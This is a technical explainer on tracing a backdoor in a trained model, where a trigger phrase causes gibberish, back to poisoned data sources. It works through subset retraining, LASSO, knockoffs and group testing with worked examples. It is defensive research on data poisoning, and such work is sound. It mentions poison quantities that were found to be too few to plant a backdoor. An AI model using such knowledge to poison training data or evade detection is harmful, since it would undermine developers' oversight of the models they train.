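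∫₀¹ C(*N* − 1, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻¹⁻ʲ d*p* = 1/*N*,

where C(*N* − 1, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* sources from *N* − 1. The result does not depend on *j*. With 400 sources, every size from 0 to 399 has a chance of 1 in 400, and all subsets of a given size are equally likely. That is also the distribution of the group already present when a source joins in random order.

The same argument is more intuitive if we imagine that each source arrives at a random time between 0 and 1. If source *n* arrives at time *p*, each other source has arrived by then with probability *p*, independently of the rest, and the other sources that have arrived make up *S*′.

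The Shapley values of all the sources add up to the difference in score between a model trained on everything and one trained on nothing, which is generally not true of the AME. This property is useful for dividing a payment among data suppliers, but it isn't needed for finding a poisoner.

Estimating the Shapley value by drawing *p* uniformly between 0 and 1 also takes a lot of computation. When *p* is close to 1, almost every model contains the source, and when *p* is close to 0, almost none does, so there is little to compare. Lin and colleagues' regression codes a present source with a number proportional to 1/*p* and an absent one with a number proportional to −1/(1 − *p*). The first number grows without limit in size as *p* approaches 0, and the second as *p* approaches 1, so the guarantee that a few models are enough no longer holds. In their conference slides, they call the uniform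 distribution incompatible with fast estimation and replace it with a grid of values. To estimate the Shapley value itself, they draw *p* uniformly between ε and 1 − ε, for some small ε. They prove that, for a score between 0 and 1, this changes no source's value by more than 8ε.

### Dataset size and training length

Removing a source also leaves less data to train on. Suppose source 12 is a large clean archive with 26 billion of the company's 260 billion tokens. At *p* = ½, a subset averages 143 billion tokens with source 12 and 117 billion without it. The developer therefore has to decide what to hold constant across training runs.

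One option is to train every model for a fixed number of passes over its data. Models then train on each document equally often, but those with source 12 train for 22% longer than those without it. If longer training makes the backdoor stronger or ordinary gibberish rarer, source 12 will appear to affect the score even though it contains no poison. The other option is to train every model for a fixed number of steps, where a step is one update of the model's parameters on a batch of examples. If every model trains on 130 billion tokens, it trains on each document 0.91 times on average when source 12 is present and 1.11 times when it is absent. Removing source 12 then increases the model's exposure to the poison, so source 12 may appear in the regression to protect against the backdoor.

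In one sense these are real effects of source 12, since removing it from the company's own training run would also produce them. But the developer wants to know who planted the behaviour, and identifying an archive that merely dilutes the poison doesn't help with that. Fixed passes seem preferable here. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data, and fixed passes keep the exposure to each poisoned document the same. However, models trained on small subsets get little training this way and may write gibberish for that reason alone. Scoring each prompt with and without the trigger removes much of this problem.

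When Lin and colleagues briefly retrained a finished model on each subset, they used the same number of steps every time but made the batches smaller for smaller subsets, so that each example still came up about once. The models collapsed when the batches became too small, so the researchers set a minimum of 100 images per batch for CIFAR-10. With that minimum, a run of 100 steps would go through a subset of 25,000 images once, in batches of 250, but would go through a subset of 500 images 20 times, because the batches could not be smaller than 100.

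Fixing the number of sources per subset, as in the datamodels design, would not solve the problem, because a company's sources can differ in size by a factor of a thousand. That design worked for Ilyas and colleagues because their units were single images, which all count the same. Splitting the largest sources before drawing the subsets would help more. If the developer divided source 12 into ten parts, each part would change the amount of training data by only about 2%. But if a split source is poisoned, several of its parts may contain poison, and each could then hide the effect of the others.

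## How sparse regression estimates each source's effect

Let *X* be the membership table in numerical form, with one row for each of the *M* subset models and one column for each of the *N* sources, and let *y* be the list of outcome scores. The regression predicts a model's score by multiplying each entry in the model's row by the corresponding source's coefficient, β, and adding up the results. The developer looks for coefficients that bring these predictions close to the actual scores in *y*.

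The simplest entries are the 1s and 0s used earlier. Ilyas and colleagues used these with an intercept, a constant added to every prediction. This works if all the subsets have the same size or inclusion probability. With a grid of probabilities, differences in subset size can make a clean source look poisoned, as they did for source 12.

Lin and colleagues prevent this by making the entries depend on *p*. If the developer drew a subset with inclusion probability *p*, the entry for source *n* in that row is

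1/(√*v* · *p*) if the source is in the subset, and

−1/(√*v* · (1 − *p*)) if it is not,

where *v* is the mean of 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) over the values of *p* in use. For the grid 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, *v* is 5.21 and the entries are as follows.

| *p* | Entry if the source is in | Entry if it is out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.19 | −0.55 |
| 0.4 | 1.10 | −0.73 |
| 0.6 | 0.73 | −1.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.55 | −2.19 |

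At each value of *p*, a column's entries average zero. At *p* = 0.2, for example, a fifth of them are 2.19 and the rest are −0.55. A column therefore carries no information about whether a subset was large or small, so source 12 no longer gets credit for the effects of other sources that tend to be included with it. The rarer of inclusion and exclusion has the larger entry in magnitude, which gives every value of *p* the same weight in the final estimate. If every subset has *p* = ½, then *v* = 4 and the entries are +1 and −1.

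### Why the coefficient equals the average marginal effect

Let *Y* be the score of a randomly drawn subset model and *X*ₙ its entry for source *n*. Imagine an unlimited supply of models, so that chance plays no part. The best linear coefficients are those that minimise the average squared error,

E[(*Y* − Σ βₙ*X*ₙ)²].

Multiplying this out gives three kinds of term: E[*Y*²], which does not depend on the coefficients; −2βₙE[*X*ₙ*Y*] for each source; and βᵢβⱼE[*X*ᵢ*X*ⱼ] for each pair of sources, including each source paired with itself.

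For two different sources, E[*X*ᵢ*X*ⱼ] is zero, because at any given *p* the developer includes them independently and each entry averages zero. For a source paired with itself, the average at a given *p* is

*p* · 1/(*vp*²) + (1 − *p*) · 1/(*v*(1 − *p*)²) = 1/(*vp*(1 − *p*)),

and the mean of this over the grid is *v*/*v* = 1. The average squared error is therefore

E[*Y*²] + Σ (βₙ² − 2βₙE[*X*ₙ*Y*]).

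No term now involves two sources, so each coefficient has its own small minimisation problem, with the solution βₙ = E[*X*ₙ*Y*].

It remains to work out E[*X*ₙ*Y*]. At a given *p*, source *n* is present with probability *p* and then has the entry 1/(√*v* · *p*). The two *p*'s cancel, leaving the average score with the source present, divided by √*v*. The same happens with 1 − *p* when the source is absent, with a minus sign. So

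E[*X*ₙ*Y* | *p*] = (E[*Y* | *p*, *n* present] − E[*Y* | *p*, *n* absent]) / √*v*.

Averaging over the grid turns the difference on the right into the average marginal effect, and so βₙ = AME(*n*)/√*v*. To get the effect itself, the developer multiplies the coefficient by √*v*. (The pseudocode in Lin and colleagues' paper leaves √*v* out of the entries. Anyone who follows it should multiply by *v* instead.)

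This argument does not assume that the score is a sum of separate effects. Suppose three sources contain parts of an attack, and the score is 1 if at least two of them are present and 0 otherwise. Lin and colleagues used this rule in a simulation with 1,000 sources. Adding one of the three changes the score only if exactly one of the other two is present. At *p* = ½, that happens half the time, so the AME is 0.5 and the coefficient is 0.25. The linear formula, with the average score of 0.5 as its intercept, predicts 1.25, 0.75, 0.25 and −0.25 for subsets with three, two, one and none of these sources. The true scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Every prediction is wrong by 0.25, and one is above the maximum possible score, yet all three coefficients exactly equal the AME divided by √*v*.

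A developer can therefore trust a coefficient as an average effect without trusting the formula's prediction for a particular combination of sources. This is also true for yes/no scores, because the proof above covers them. Ilyas and colleagues avoid such scores partly because least-squares regression isn't designed for outcomes with only two values, which is a good reason when the goal is prediction, as theirs was.

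### LASSO and a worked example

With a limited number of models, the raw coefficients contain noise, so almost every clean source gets a small coefficient instead of zero. LASSO deals with this by adding a penalty to the squared error. It minimises

Σ (score − prediction)² + λ Σ |βₙ|,

where the first sum is over the models and the second is over the sources. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0, this is ordinary least squares.

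An example with seven sources and eight models at *p* = ½ is small enough to work by hand. The subsets are arranged so that each source is in four of them and any two sources are together in exactly two. Source 5 is poisoned and raises the score from 0.05 to 0.95. Noise moves each score by up to 0.04.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | 0.96 |
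| B | + | + | − | + | − | − | − | 0.08 |
| C | + | − | + | − | + | − | − | 0.91 |
| D | + | − | − | − | − | + | + | 0.07 |
| E | − | + | + | − | − | + | − | 0.03 |
| F | − | + | − | − | + | − | + | 0.98 |
| G | − | − | + | + | − | − | + | 0.06 |
| H | − | − | − | + | + | + | − | 0.91 |
| Raw coefficient | 0.005 | 0.013 | −0.010 | 0.003 | 0.440 | −0.008 | 0.018 | |
| LASSO, λ = 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.340 | 0 | 0 | |

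Because the design is balanced, a source's raw coefficient is the total score of the models trained on it minus the total score of the others, all divided by eight. For source 5, this is (3.76 − 0.24)/8 = 0.44. Without noise it would be 0.45, which is the true effect of 0.90 divided by √*v* = 2.

For a source with raw coefficient *b*, the part of the LASSO objective that depends on its β is

8(β − *b*)² + λ|β|.

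If *b* is positive, the slope of this expression for positive β is 16(β − *b*) + λ, which is zero at β = *b* − λ/16. In general, the penalty moves each coefficient towards zero by λ/(2*M*), and any coefficient within that distance of zero becomes exactly zero. With λ = 1.6 and eight models, the shift is 0.1. Source 5's coefficient drops from 0.44 to 0.34, and the other six become zero.

In this example, any λ from 0.28 to just below 7.04 gives the same answer. Below 0.28, source 7 would also have a non-zero coefficient, and at 7.04, source 5's coefficient would become zero. With a weaker backdoor or noisier scores, this range would be much narrower and might not exist.

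Shrinkage makes LASSO a poor measure of effect size. Doubling the LASSO coefficient of 0.34 gives an estimated effect of 0.68, well below the true 0.90. A simple correction is to then run an ordinary regression on only the sources LASSO selected, which here restores the coefficient to 0.44 and gives an estimated effect of 0.88.

A value of λ can't be carried over directly from one formula to another. Ilyas and colleagues use the average squared error instead of the sum, so with this table they would need λ = 0.2 to get the same coefficients. In practice, developers choose λ by *cross-validation*, which means fitting the regression on some of the models and testing its predictions on the rest. Lin and colleagues split their models into 20 parts and left out each part in turn. They then took the largest λ whose prediction error was within one standard error of the lowest. This choice tends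 to shorten the list of suspected sources, but it can miss a poisoned source whose effect is weak.

### Fewer models than sources

The example had more models than sources, so ordinary regression would have been enough. A smaller version with only models A, B, C and E, and no noise, shows what LASSO adds when there are few models. After subtracting the average of 0.50, the scores are 0.45, −0.45, 0.45 and −0.45.

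Giving source 5 alone a coefficient of 0.45 fits these scores perfectly. So does giving coefficients of 0.225 to sources 1, 3 and 7 and −0.225 to source 2, though all four are clean. Ordinary least squares cannot distinguish between these solutions. LASSO also penalises the sum of absolute coefficients, which is 0.45 for the correct solution and 0.90 for the other, so it favours the correct one.

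This happens because the entries are all +1 or −1, so no prediction can be larger in size than the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Fitting a score of 0.45 therefore takes a sum of at least 0.45, and the only other sources that could fit it with a sum that small are those present in exactly the same models as source 5, or in exactly the opposite ones. A penalty on the *squares* of the coefficients would not work here, because the squares add up to 0.2025 for both explanations, and a half-and-half mixture of the two, which spreads the effect over five sources, has an even smaller total.

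LASSO can't separate two sources that were in exactly the same subsets. Separating 400 sources therefore takes at least nine models, since eight allow only 256 patterns of inclusion. Some published attributions use far fewer subsets than they would need to give every source its own pattern. In one test on safety fine-tuning data, Dagli and colleagues used five subsets for about 252,000 training examples. Five subsets allow at most 32 patterns, so thousands of examples must have shared a pattern, and LASSO couldn't have separated them.

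Fitting the sources together also reduces noise. In the running example, once the regression accounts for source 217, the standard error of a clean source's estimated effect drops from about 0.08 to about 0.02.

Lin and colleagues compared LASSO with simple differences in average score on real attacks, setting the simple method's threshold so that both methods found the same share of poisoned sources. On Amazon book reviews, both found 98% of the poisoned sources. Of the sources LASSO selected, 98% were poisoned, compared with 6% for the simple method. LASSO did better in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was an attack on CIFAR-10, where 16% of the sources LASSO selected were clean and the simple method selected no clean sources.

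### The error bound and its assumptions

For a table with random rows, Lin and colleagues prove a bound on the total error of the LASSO coefficients. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖β̂ − AME/√*v*‖₂ ≤ *C* · √(*k* log *N* / *M*),

where β̂ is the list of LASSO coefficients and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared errors over all *N* sources. *C* is a constant that depends on δ and on the range of the table's entries, but not on the number of sources or models. The proof applies a general theorem on LASSO that Guillaume Lecué and Shahar Mendelson published in 2018.

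If this total error is less than half the true coefficient of the weakest poisoned source, every poisoned source has a larger estimated coefficient than any clean one. Suppose the weakest poisoned source has a true coefficient of 0.40 and the total error is 0.15. Its estimate is then at least 0.25, and no clean source's estimate exceeds 0.15.

The bound rests on these assumptions:

- Sparsity: at most *k* of the sources have a non-zero AME.
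- Bounded entries: the entries of *X* lie in a fixed range, and the score lies between 0 and 1.
- Independent rows: the developer makes a fresh random draw of *p* and of the sources for every model. The balanced table above does not satisfy this, since its rows were chosen to fit together; it needs no such theorem because its columns are exactly uncorrelated.
- Enough models: *M* is at least *k*(1 + log(*N*/*k*)), and *N* is at least 3. For five poisoned sources among 400, this comes to 27 models.
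- A suitable λ: the theorem guarantees that some value of λ achieves the bound but doesn't identify it. Cross-validation is a practical substitute that the proof does not cover.

The theorem does not assume a linear response. It treats as error anything the linear formula fails to explain, whether from random seeds or from interactions between sources. Large interactions still make the estimates less precise.

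The formula is most useful for predicting how the required number of models grows. Halving the error takes four times as many models, and doubling the number of poisoned sources takes twice as many. The number of clean sources matters much less. Going from 400 sources to 4,000 increases the number of models needed by only 38%.

A developer can't use this guarantee to decide how many models to train, because nobody has a useful value for *C*. With one poisoned source among 400 and 100 models, the square root is 0.24. If *C* were 1, the guarantee would allow an error of more than half of source 217's coefficient of 0.40, which is slightly too large to ensure that source 217 ranks first. If *C* were 5, the guarantee would be useless at this scale, though the method could still work. The 27 models above are likewise only the minimum for the theorem to apply.

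### Inclusion probabilities near 0 or 1

The Shapley value needs *p* to be drawn uniformly, but that draw makes *v* infinite and violates the requirement that entries be bounded.

Values of *p* that are merely small cause a milder version of the problem. For a given amount of noise in the scores, the standard error of an estimated AME is proportional to √*v*, so the number of models needed for a given precision is proportional to *v*. The value of *v* is 4 for *p* = ½ and 5.21 for the grid from 0.2 to 0.8, so the grid needs about 30% more models. Lin and colleagues used a lower grid (0.01, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5) when they briefly retrained a finished model. Its *v* is 21.9, so it needs 5.5 times as many models as *p* = ½. This comparison leaves out the benefit of the lower values, which reach the part of the response curve where the poison makes a difference.

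Most of this increase comes from *p* = 0.01. A source present in a subset drawn at *p* = 0.01 has an entry of 21.4, compared with 0.43 at *p* = 0.5. With 100 models, about 17 would have *p* = 0.01, and a typical source would be in none of their subsets. If a clean source happened to be in one, a single noisy score could change its coefficient considerably.

Lin and colleagues also describe an encoding that keeps the entries small: √*v* · (1 − *p*) for a source that is present and −√*v* · *p* for one that is absent. To keep the coefficient equal to AME/√*v*, the developer has to draw extreme values of *p* more often, in proportion to 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)). In their tests on estimating the Shapley value, this version did slightly better than the original. It still requires *v* to be finite, and the extra training takes a different form, since with the lower grid 77% of all models would have to be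 trained at *p* = 0.01.

### Approximate sparsity

Exact sparsity is unlikely in a real training set, because most of the company's 400 sources probably influence at least slightly how often the model writes gibberish. Lin and colleagues therefore extend their result to *approximate* sparsity, where *k* sources have large effects and the others have small ones. Let σₖ be the sum of the absolute values of all coefficients except the *k* largest. The guarantee still holds if σₖ is small enough, but the error it allows no longer falls to zero as the number of models grows. It levels off at roughly σₖ/√*k* times another unknown constant.

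This can make the guarantee very pessimistic. Suppose source 217 has an effect of 0.80, and each of the other 399 sources has an effect of 0.002 in one direction or the other. The sizes of the small effects add up to 0.798, so σ₁ is almost as large as the coefficient of source 217, and the guarantee may be useless. But at *p* = ½, the small effects mostly cancel out and change a model's score by only about 0.02. This is much less than the seed noise of 0.10 assumed earlier, so LASSO should still find source 217 easily.

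Lin and colleagues may have seen the levelling-off in an experiment with 1,000 images of handwritten digits, ten of them poisoned. With few models, their estimates of the Shapley value were among the most accurate. With more than 50,000 models, their estimates were slightly less accurate than those of KernelSHAP, an established regression method that does not need sparsity. Lin and colleagues think the likely reason is that the sparsity is only approximate. The difference would hardly matter to a developer who can train only a few hundred models.

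Sparse regression has a more serious problem when a behaviour has no small set of causes. When Lin and colleagues applied the method to 39 unpoisoned test images, LASSO failed to finish within an hour for four that the main model had classified correctly. They suggest that no sparse solution may exist for these four. It seems plausible that a classifier recognises a typical cat because of thousands of cat pictures, each of which has little effect.

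LASSO's penalty produces short lists of sources whether or not the true influences are sparse, so it is hard to judge from the output alone whether a behaviour is sparse. Dagli and colleagues report that a typical prediction in their pretraining experiments had only 53 to 56 training examples with non-zero coefficients. They take this as consistent with successful sparse recovery, but the penalty could also explain it. A better check is how well the regression predicts the scores of models it was not fitted on. If many small effects matter, a short list of sources will predict those scores poorly.

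### Sparse designs and the expander condition

Dagli and colleagues prove that sparse recovery works under different conditions, with entries of 0 or 1 and each training example in exactly *d* subsets. If *k* of the *n* examples matter, the number of subsets they need is proportional to *k* log(*n*/*k*). In their largest setting, *n* is about 11.4 million. For *k* = 50, *k* log(*n*/*k*) is about 617, and they used 1,000 subsets. This comparison is rough because it leaves out the constant of proportionality.

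They require the table to be an *expander*, meaning that any small group of examples shares few subsets. If no two examples in a group shared a subset, the group would appear in *d* distinct subsets for each member. In their version of an expander, every group of up to 2*k* examples appears in more than five sixths of that number of distinct subsets.

To see why this helps, suppose that a false explanation fits all the scores as well as the true one. The differences between the two sets of coefficients must then cancel out in every subset. Most subsets that contain one of the *k* examples that matter contain none of the others, so changes to these examples' coefficients can be cancelled only by changes to the coefficients of many examples outside the *k*. Dagli and colleagues prove that these other changes must be larger in total than the changes to the *k* coefficients. The false explanation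 therefore has a larger sum of absolute coefficients, and minimising that sum gives the true one.

Designs at *p* = ½ fail this condition, and so do much sparser ones. With five poisoned sources, any ten sources together would have to appear in more than 8.3*d* distinct subsets, so each source could be in at most 12% of all subsets.

The failure is specific to counting shared subsets. Two columns of 0s and 1s at *p* = ½ overlap heavily because both average ½, even if the sources are unrelated. The AME encoding removes that average, so positive and negative products balance and columns for different sources are uncorrelated at any density. The variance of the prediction Σ βₙ*X*ₙ is then Σ βₙ² for any coefficients, so the effects of different sources cannot cancel each other across the whole distribution of subsets. Lin and colleagues' proof uses this property where Dagli and colleagues' proof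 counts subsets, so it doesn't need an expander. At a single inclusion probability, fitting an intercept to a 0/1 table also removes the averages, but Dagli and colleagues' formula has no intercept.

The expander theorem gives a stronger guarantee when its conditions hold, because it recovers the effects exactly rather than within some error. But it assumes that the scores are exact sums of individual effects, with no noise. Dagli and colleagues note that their measurements, which come from a substitute for training, satisfy this only approximately. Lin and colleagues' assumptions are closer to reality for a developer who retrains models with random seeds and whose sources may interact.

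### Group testing

An older method, *group testing*, also finds a few culprits among many candidates by testing them in combination. In 1943 the economist Robert Dorfman proposed pooling blood samples to screen American army recruits for syphilis. A negative result would clear everyone in the pool with one test. Group testing uses only yes/no results and assumes that any one positive sample is enough to make the pool positive.

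A developer could use subset models in the same way. If a model does not write gibberish in response to the phrase, every source it was trained on is cleared. If source 217 is the only poisoned source and *p* = ½, each model has a one in four chance of clearing a given clean source, since source 217 must be absent and the clean source present. After 32 models, the chance that any of the 399 clean sources has not been cleared is about 4%. This method does not require choosing λ, and its reasoning is easy to explain to an accused vendor.

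In this simple version, a single false negative clears a poisoned source. Suppose each model trained on source 217 has a 5% chance of not learning the backdoor. About 16 of the 32 models are trained on that source, so there is a 56% chance that at least one of them doesn't learn the backdoor and the source is cleared. In the regression, one such failure would lower the average score of the models with source 217 by only about 0.05. Group testing can tolerate errors if the developer requires several negative results before clearing a source, but this takes more models.

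The "any one suffices" rule is also a strong assumption about the attack. If two sources produce gibberish only together, some models trained on each without the other will behave normally, and group testing will rule out both. But the regression gives both a positive coefficient, because each raises the average score when the other is present.

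## From coefficients to a list of suspect sources

A clean source can get a non-zero LASSO coefficient just because it was in many of the subsets whose models happened to score high. In the running example, seed noise gives each clean source's raw coefficient a standard error of about 0.01. With 100 models, the penalty sets a coefficient to zero only if its raw value is smaller in magnitude than λ/200. The number of clean sources left on the list therefore depends on λ.

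### Choosing λ

The minimum-error rule selects the λ with the lowest cross-validation error. The one-standard-error rule, which Lin and colleagues used in their poisoning tests, selects a larger λ with a slightly higher error.

The minimum-error rule tends to select too many sources. A penalty large enough to exclude every clean source also shrinks the coefficient of source 217, which hurts the predictions more than a few small coefficients on clean sources do.

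Suppose a second poisoned source, source 301, raises the gibberish rate by only 0.06, so its true coefficient is 0.03. Suppose also that the two rules give λ = 4.5 and λ = 8. If we treat the columns of the table as uncorrelated, the results are approximately as follows.

| | Minimum error (λ = 4.5) | One standard error (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of selecting source 217 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
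| Chance of selecting source 301 | 77% | 16% |
| Expected number of clean sources with positive coefficients | 5 | 0.01 |

The first rule probably finds both poisoned sources, but most of the sources it lists are clean. The second rule gives a precise list but probably leaves out source 301.

Lin and colleagues saw a similar trade-off. With the one-standard-error rule, precision fell sharply once recall passed a certain level, presumably because the sources still missing all had coefficients of zero and could not be ranked. Precision fell more gradually with the minimum-error rule. They switched to that rule to explain predictions on unpoisoned photographs, where the one-standard-error rule selected few images or none.

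Neither rule tells the developer how many sources on the list are clean, but adding fake sources to the regression gives an estimate.

### Adding fake sources

A *knockoff* is a fake source variable that resembles a real one but cannot have influenced the score. *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2015) introduced the idea for linear models with at least as many measurements as variables. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) extended it to any number of variables and any relationship between them and the outcome, as long as the distribution of the variables is known. This condition is hard to meet in genetics, where researchers have to model which gene variants tend to occur together. Here, the developer knows the distribution exactly because they drew the subsets themselves.

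The version that Lin and colleagues adapted for training data works like this:

1. Draw the knockoffs. For every subset model and every source, the developer makes a second random draw with the same *p* and records the result in a new column. The 400 sources get 400 knockoffs. These play no part in training, so the developer needs no new models.
2. Fit one LASSO regression to all 800 columns, with the same encoding for real and fake sources and extra columns that indicate the value of *p*. Cross-validation can choose λ if it uses the whole table and so treats real and fake sources alike.
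3. Compare each source with its knockoff. If their coefficients are β̂ₙ and β̃ₙ, the comparison is
 *W*ₙ = max(β̂ₙ, 0) − max(β̃ₙ, 0).
 Negative coefficients count as zero, since a source that reduces the behaviour is not a suspect.
4. Choose *q*, the tolerated share of false accusations. The threshold *t* is the smallest τ, among the sizes of the non-zero *W*s, for which
 (number of sources with *W*ₙ ≤ −τ) / (number of sources with *W*ₙ ≥ τ) ≤ *q*.
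5. Accuse every source with *W*ₙ ≥ *t*. If no τ meets the condition, accuse none.

If a source has no effect on the score, its real and fake columns are interchangeable. Swapping them reverses the sign of *W* but not its size, so *W* is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of clean sources with *W* ≤ −τ is therefore a fair estimate of the number of clean sources with *W* ≥ τ. If a poisoned source also has *W* ≤ −τ, the estimate is slightly too high, which makes the procedure more cautious.

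Suppose five of the 400 sources are poisoned and only eight have a non-zero *W*. The last column gives the ratio from step 4 when τ equals the size of that row's *W*.

| Source | Truth | Real coefficient | Knockoff coefficient | *W* | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 217 | poisoned | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 | 0/1 = 0 |
| 88 | poisoned | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 | 0/2 = 0 |
| 341 | poisoned | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0/3 = 0 |
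| 52 | poisoned | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | 0/4 = 0 |
| 160 | clean | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 12 | clean | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 305 | clean | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 274 | poisoned | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 2/6 = 0.33 |

At *q* = 0.1, the threshold is 0.09 and the developer accuses sources 217, 88, 341 and 52. All four are poisoned, so precision is 100%, but recall is 80% because the list misses source 274. At *q* = 0.2, the threshold drops to 0.04, which adds source 12 to the list. Source 12 is clean, so precision falls to 80% and recall stays at 80%.

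Lin and colleagues set *q* to zero in most of their experiments, so they flagged only sources whose *W* exceeded the absolute value of the most negative *W*. In their tests on poisoned CIFAR-10 images, higher values of *q* raised recall slightly but lowered precision considerably.

### What the guarantee covers

Let *A* be the number of accused sources and *F* the number of those that are clean. The *false discovery rate* is the average of *F*/*A* over repeated investigations, where an empty list counts as zero. The procedure above controls a modified version of it:

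E[*F* / (*A* + 1/*q*)] ≤ *q*.

(Lin and colleagues' paper prints the number of *correct* selections in the numerator, which must be a slip. With *q* = 0.1, a perfect list of 100 poisoned sources would then give 100/110 and break the bound.)

The added 1/*q* makes little difference for a list of hundreds of sources, but it badly weakens the guarantee for a short list. At *q* = 0.1, a procedure that always flagged exactly one clean source and nothing else would score 1/11, or about 0.09, which satisfies the bound.

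The formula is undefined at *q* = 0, but the coin-flip property still limits how many clean sources the developer accuses. If the clean sources are ranked by the size of their *W*, largest first, the developer can accuse the first only if its *W* is positive, which has a chance of ½. The developer can accuse the second only if both are positive, which has a chance of ¼, and so on. These chances add up to less than one, so the developer accuses fewer than one clean source on average, but the chance of accusing at least one can be as high as ½.

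That is still much better than the five clean sources expected in the earlier example with λ = 4.5. A larger λ helps further because it sets the coefficients of most clean sources and their knockoffs to zero, and the method never flags a source with *W* = 0. The high precision that Lin and colleagues report may come as much from their strict choice of λ as from the knockoffs.

A more conservative version, knockoff+, adds 1 to the numerator in step 4 and controls the ordinary false discovery rate at *q*. It returns an empty list unless it can select at least 1/*q* sources. In the example above, the lowest ratio becomes (1 + 0)/4 = 0.25, so at *q* = 0.2 the developer would accuse no one. Lin and colleagues prefer the modified guarantee because it works better when there are few poisoned sources. But Barber and Candès found that the extra 1 is necessary, both in theory and in practice, when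 there are very few discoveries. Poisoning investigations usually produce very few, so a developer should treat a short knockoff list as leads that need further testing.

The developer can test one suspect more rigorously with the *conditional randomization test* of Candès and colleagues. The developer redraws the column for source 217 at random *K* times, refits the regression each time, and counts how often the fake column's coefficient is at least as large as the real one. The p-value is (1 + that count)/(*K* + 1). If source 217 became a suspect because it ranked first among 400, the p-value must be at most 0.05/400 = 0.000125 to keep the overall risk of a false accusation at 5%. Reaching that threshold takes at least 7,999 regressions but no further model training. Testing every source in a large dataset this way would take too much computation.

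The guarantee for knockoffs assumes *conditional independence*, which means that, given *p* and which other sources are in the subset, the score doesn't depend on whether a clean source is present. An average marginal effect of zero isn't enough, because a source could raise the score in some combinations and lower it in others. The guarantee doesn't assume that the effects are linear, that few sources matter or that the noise has a particular form. But it doesn't protect a clean source from being listed as suspect if that source affects the behaviour, for instance by changing how long the model trains.

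The knockoffs must also match the way the developer drew the real subsets. If every subset contains exactly 200 sources, the real columns depend slightly on one another, and knockoffs drawn independently don't reproduce that dependence. Training twice on the same subset causes a similar mismatch if the table has a separate row for each run, because only the real entries repeat. Averaging the two scores into one row avoids this.

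The knockoffs are random, so a second set may produce a different list. Redrawing them takes little compute and shows which sources are flagged consistently, but a developer who keeps redrawing until a particular vendor appears loses the guarantee.

### Looking inside a source

Suppose source 217 is a vendor with 1,000 contributors, only one of whom wrote the poison. The vendor may have done nothing wrong, and discarding all of its data would be wasteful. Testing every contributor to every source from the start would require hundreds of thousands of columns in the regression. Lin and colleagues avoid this with a two-level design that uses the same subset models for both levels.

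To draw a subset, the developer first includes each source with probability *p*₁, then includes each item within those sources, such as a contributor's work, with probability *p*₂. The first regression has one column per source, encoded with *p*₁ as before, and produces a list of accused sources. The second has the same source columns plus one for each item inside an accused source. If only source 217 is accused, the second regression has 1,400 columns.

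The entry for an item is

1/(*p*₁*p*₂) if its source and the item are both in the subset,

−1/(*p*₁(1 − *p*₂)) if the source is in but the item is not, and

0 if the source is not in the subset.

With *p*₁ = 0.5 and *p*₂ = 0.2, these are 10, −2.5 and 0. Among subsets that contain the source, a fifth of the entries are 10 and the rest are −2.5, so they average zero. This makes the item's column uncorrelated with its source's column, so the regression can be used to separate the effect of one contributor from that of the whole vendor. If the whole source is responsible, the source column keeps its coefficient and the item columns add little.

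The developer then draws knockoffs only for the items, using *p*₂ in subsets that contain the source and entering 0 in the other subsets. The extra indicator columns now record the pair (*p*₁, *p*₂).

The developer multiplies an item's coefficient by the mean of 1/(*p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) to get the item's average effect when its source is present. Lin and colleagues used values from 0.2 to 0.8 for *p*₁ and from 0.1 to 0.5 for *p*₂. If the two are drawn independently, the mean is 15.8, while the corresponding factor for sources is 5.2. With equal noise, estimating an item's effect as precisely as a source's therefore takes about three times as many models, partly because models trained without a source provide no information about its items.

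Lin and colleagues tried the design on 307,159 Amazon book reviewers, divided into 308 groups by the date of their first review. They poisoned the reviews of 15 people in two of the groups. With 1,588 subset models, the two-level method found 60% of the poisoned reviewers with almost no false accusations, whereas a regression on all the reviewers at once found none. The analysis took 49 seconds instead of 741. But the test suited the method because all the poison was in two groups. If the 15 reviewers had been in 15 different groups, each group would probably have had a weaker effect, and the second regression includes only reviewers from groups that the first one flagged.

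The developer has to plan both levels before training, because the regression cannot separate items that were always included together. Removing items also weakens the poison. If 300 poisoned documents were spread among many contributors to source 217, a subset at *p*₂ = 0.2 would contain about 60 of them. Souly and colleagues found that 100 documents were too few to plant their backdoor, so source 217 would look clean in such subsets. Some subsets therefore need a high *p*₂.

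### Confirming the list

A developer can first check the list on subset models that were not used to choose λ or select the sources. They might make the list with 80 of the 100 models, fit an ordinary regression on the listed sources alone, and predict the scores of the other 20 models.

In the running example, the scores have a variance of 0.17 at *p* = ½, of which 0.16 comes from source 217 and 0.01 from seed noise. If source 217 is the only cause, the average squared error on the 20 held-out models should be close to 0.01. If the developer had missed another source with an effect of 0.30, the error would be about 0.03, which is clearly too high. A missed source with an effect of 0.06 would add only 0.0009, too little to detect because the error estimate from 20 models has a standard error of about 0.003. The check is also poor at catching clean sources listed by mistake, because they get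 coefficients near zero and barely change the predictions.

Another easy check is to test the subset models trained without any of the suspect sources. If one of them outputs gibberish in response to the phrase, the list is probably incomplete. With *p* = ½, about 50 of the 100 models can be used for this check if the list has one source, but only about six if it has four.

The most direct test is to retrain the full model without the suspect sources, using several seeds. The gibberish rate should fall to the level of a model that was never poisoned. Ordinary performance should also hold, since a model that has become worse at everything may also fail to show the backdoor. For comparison, the developer can instead remove clean sources of similar size and type, which should leave the gibberish rate high.

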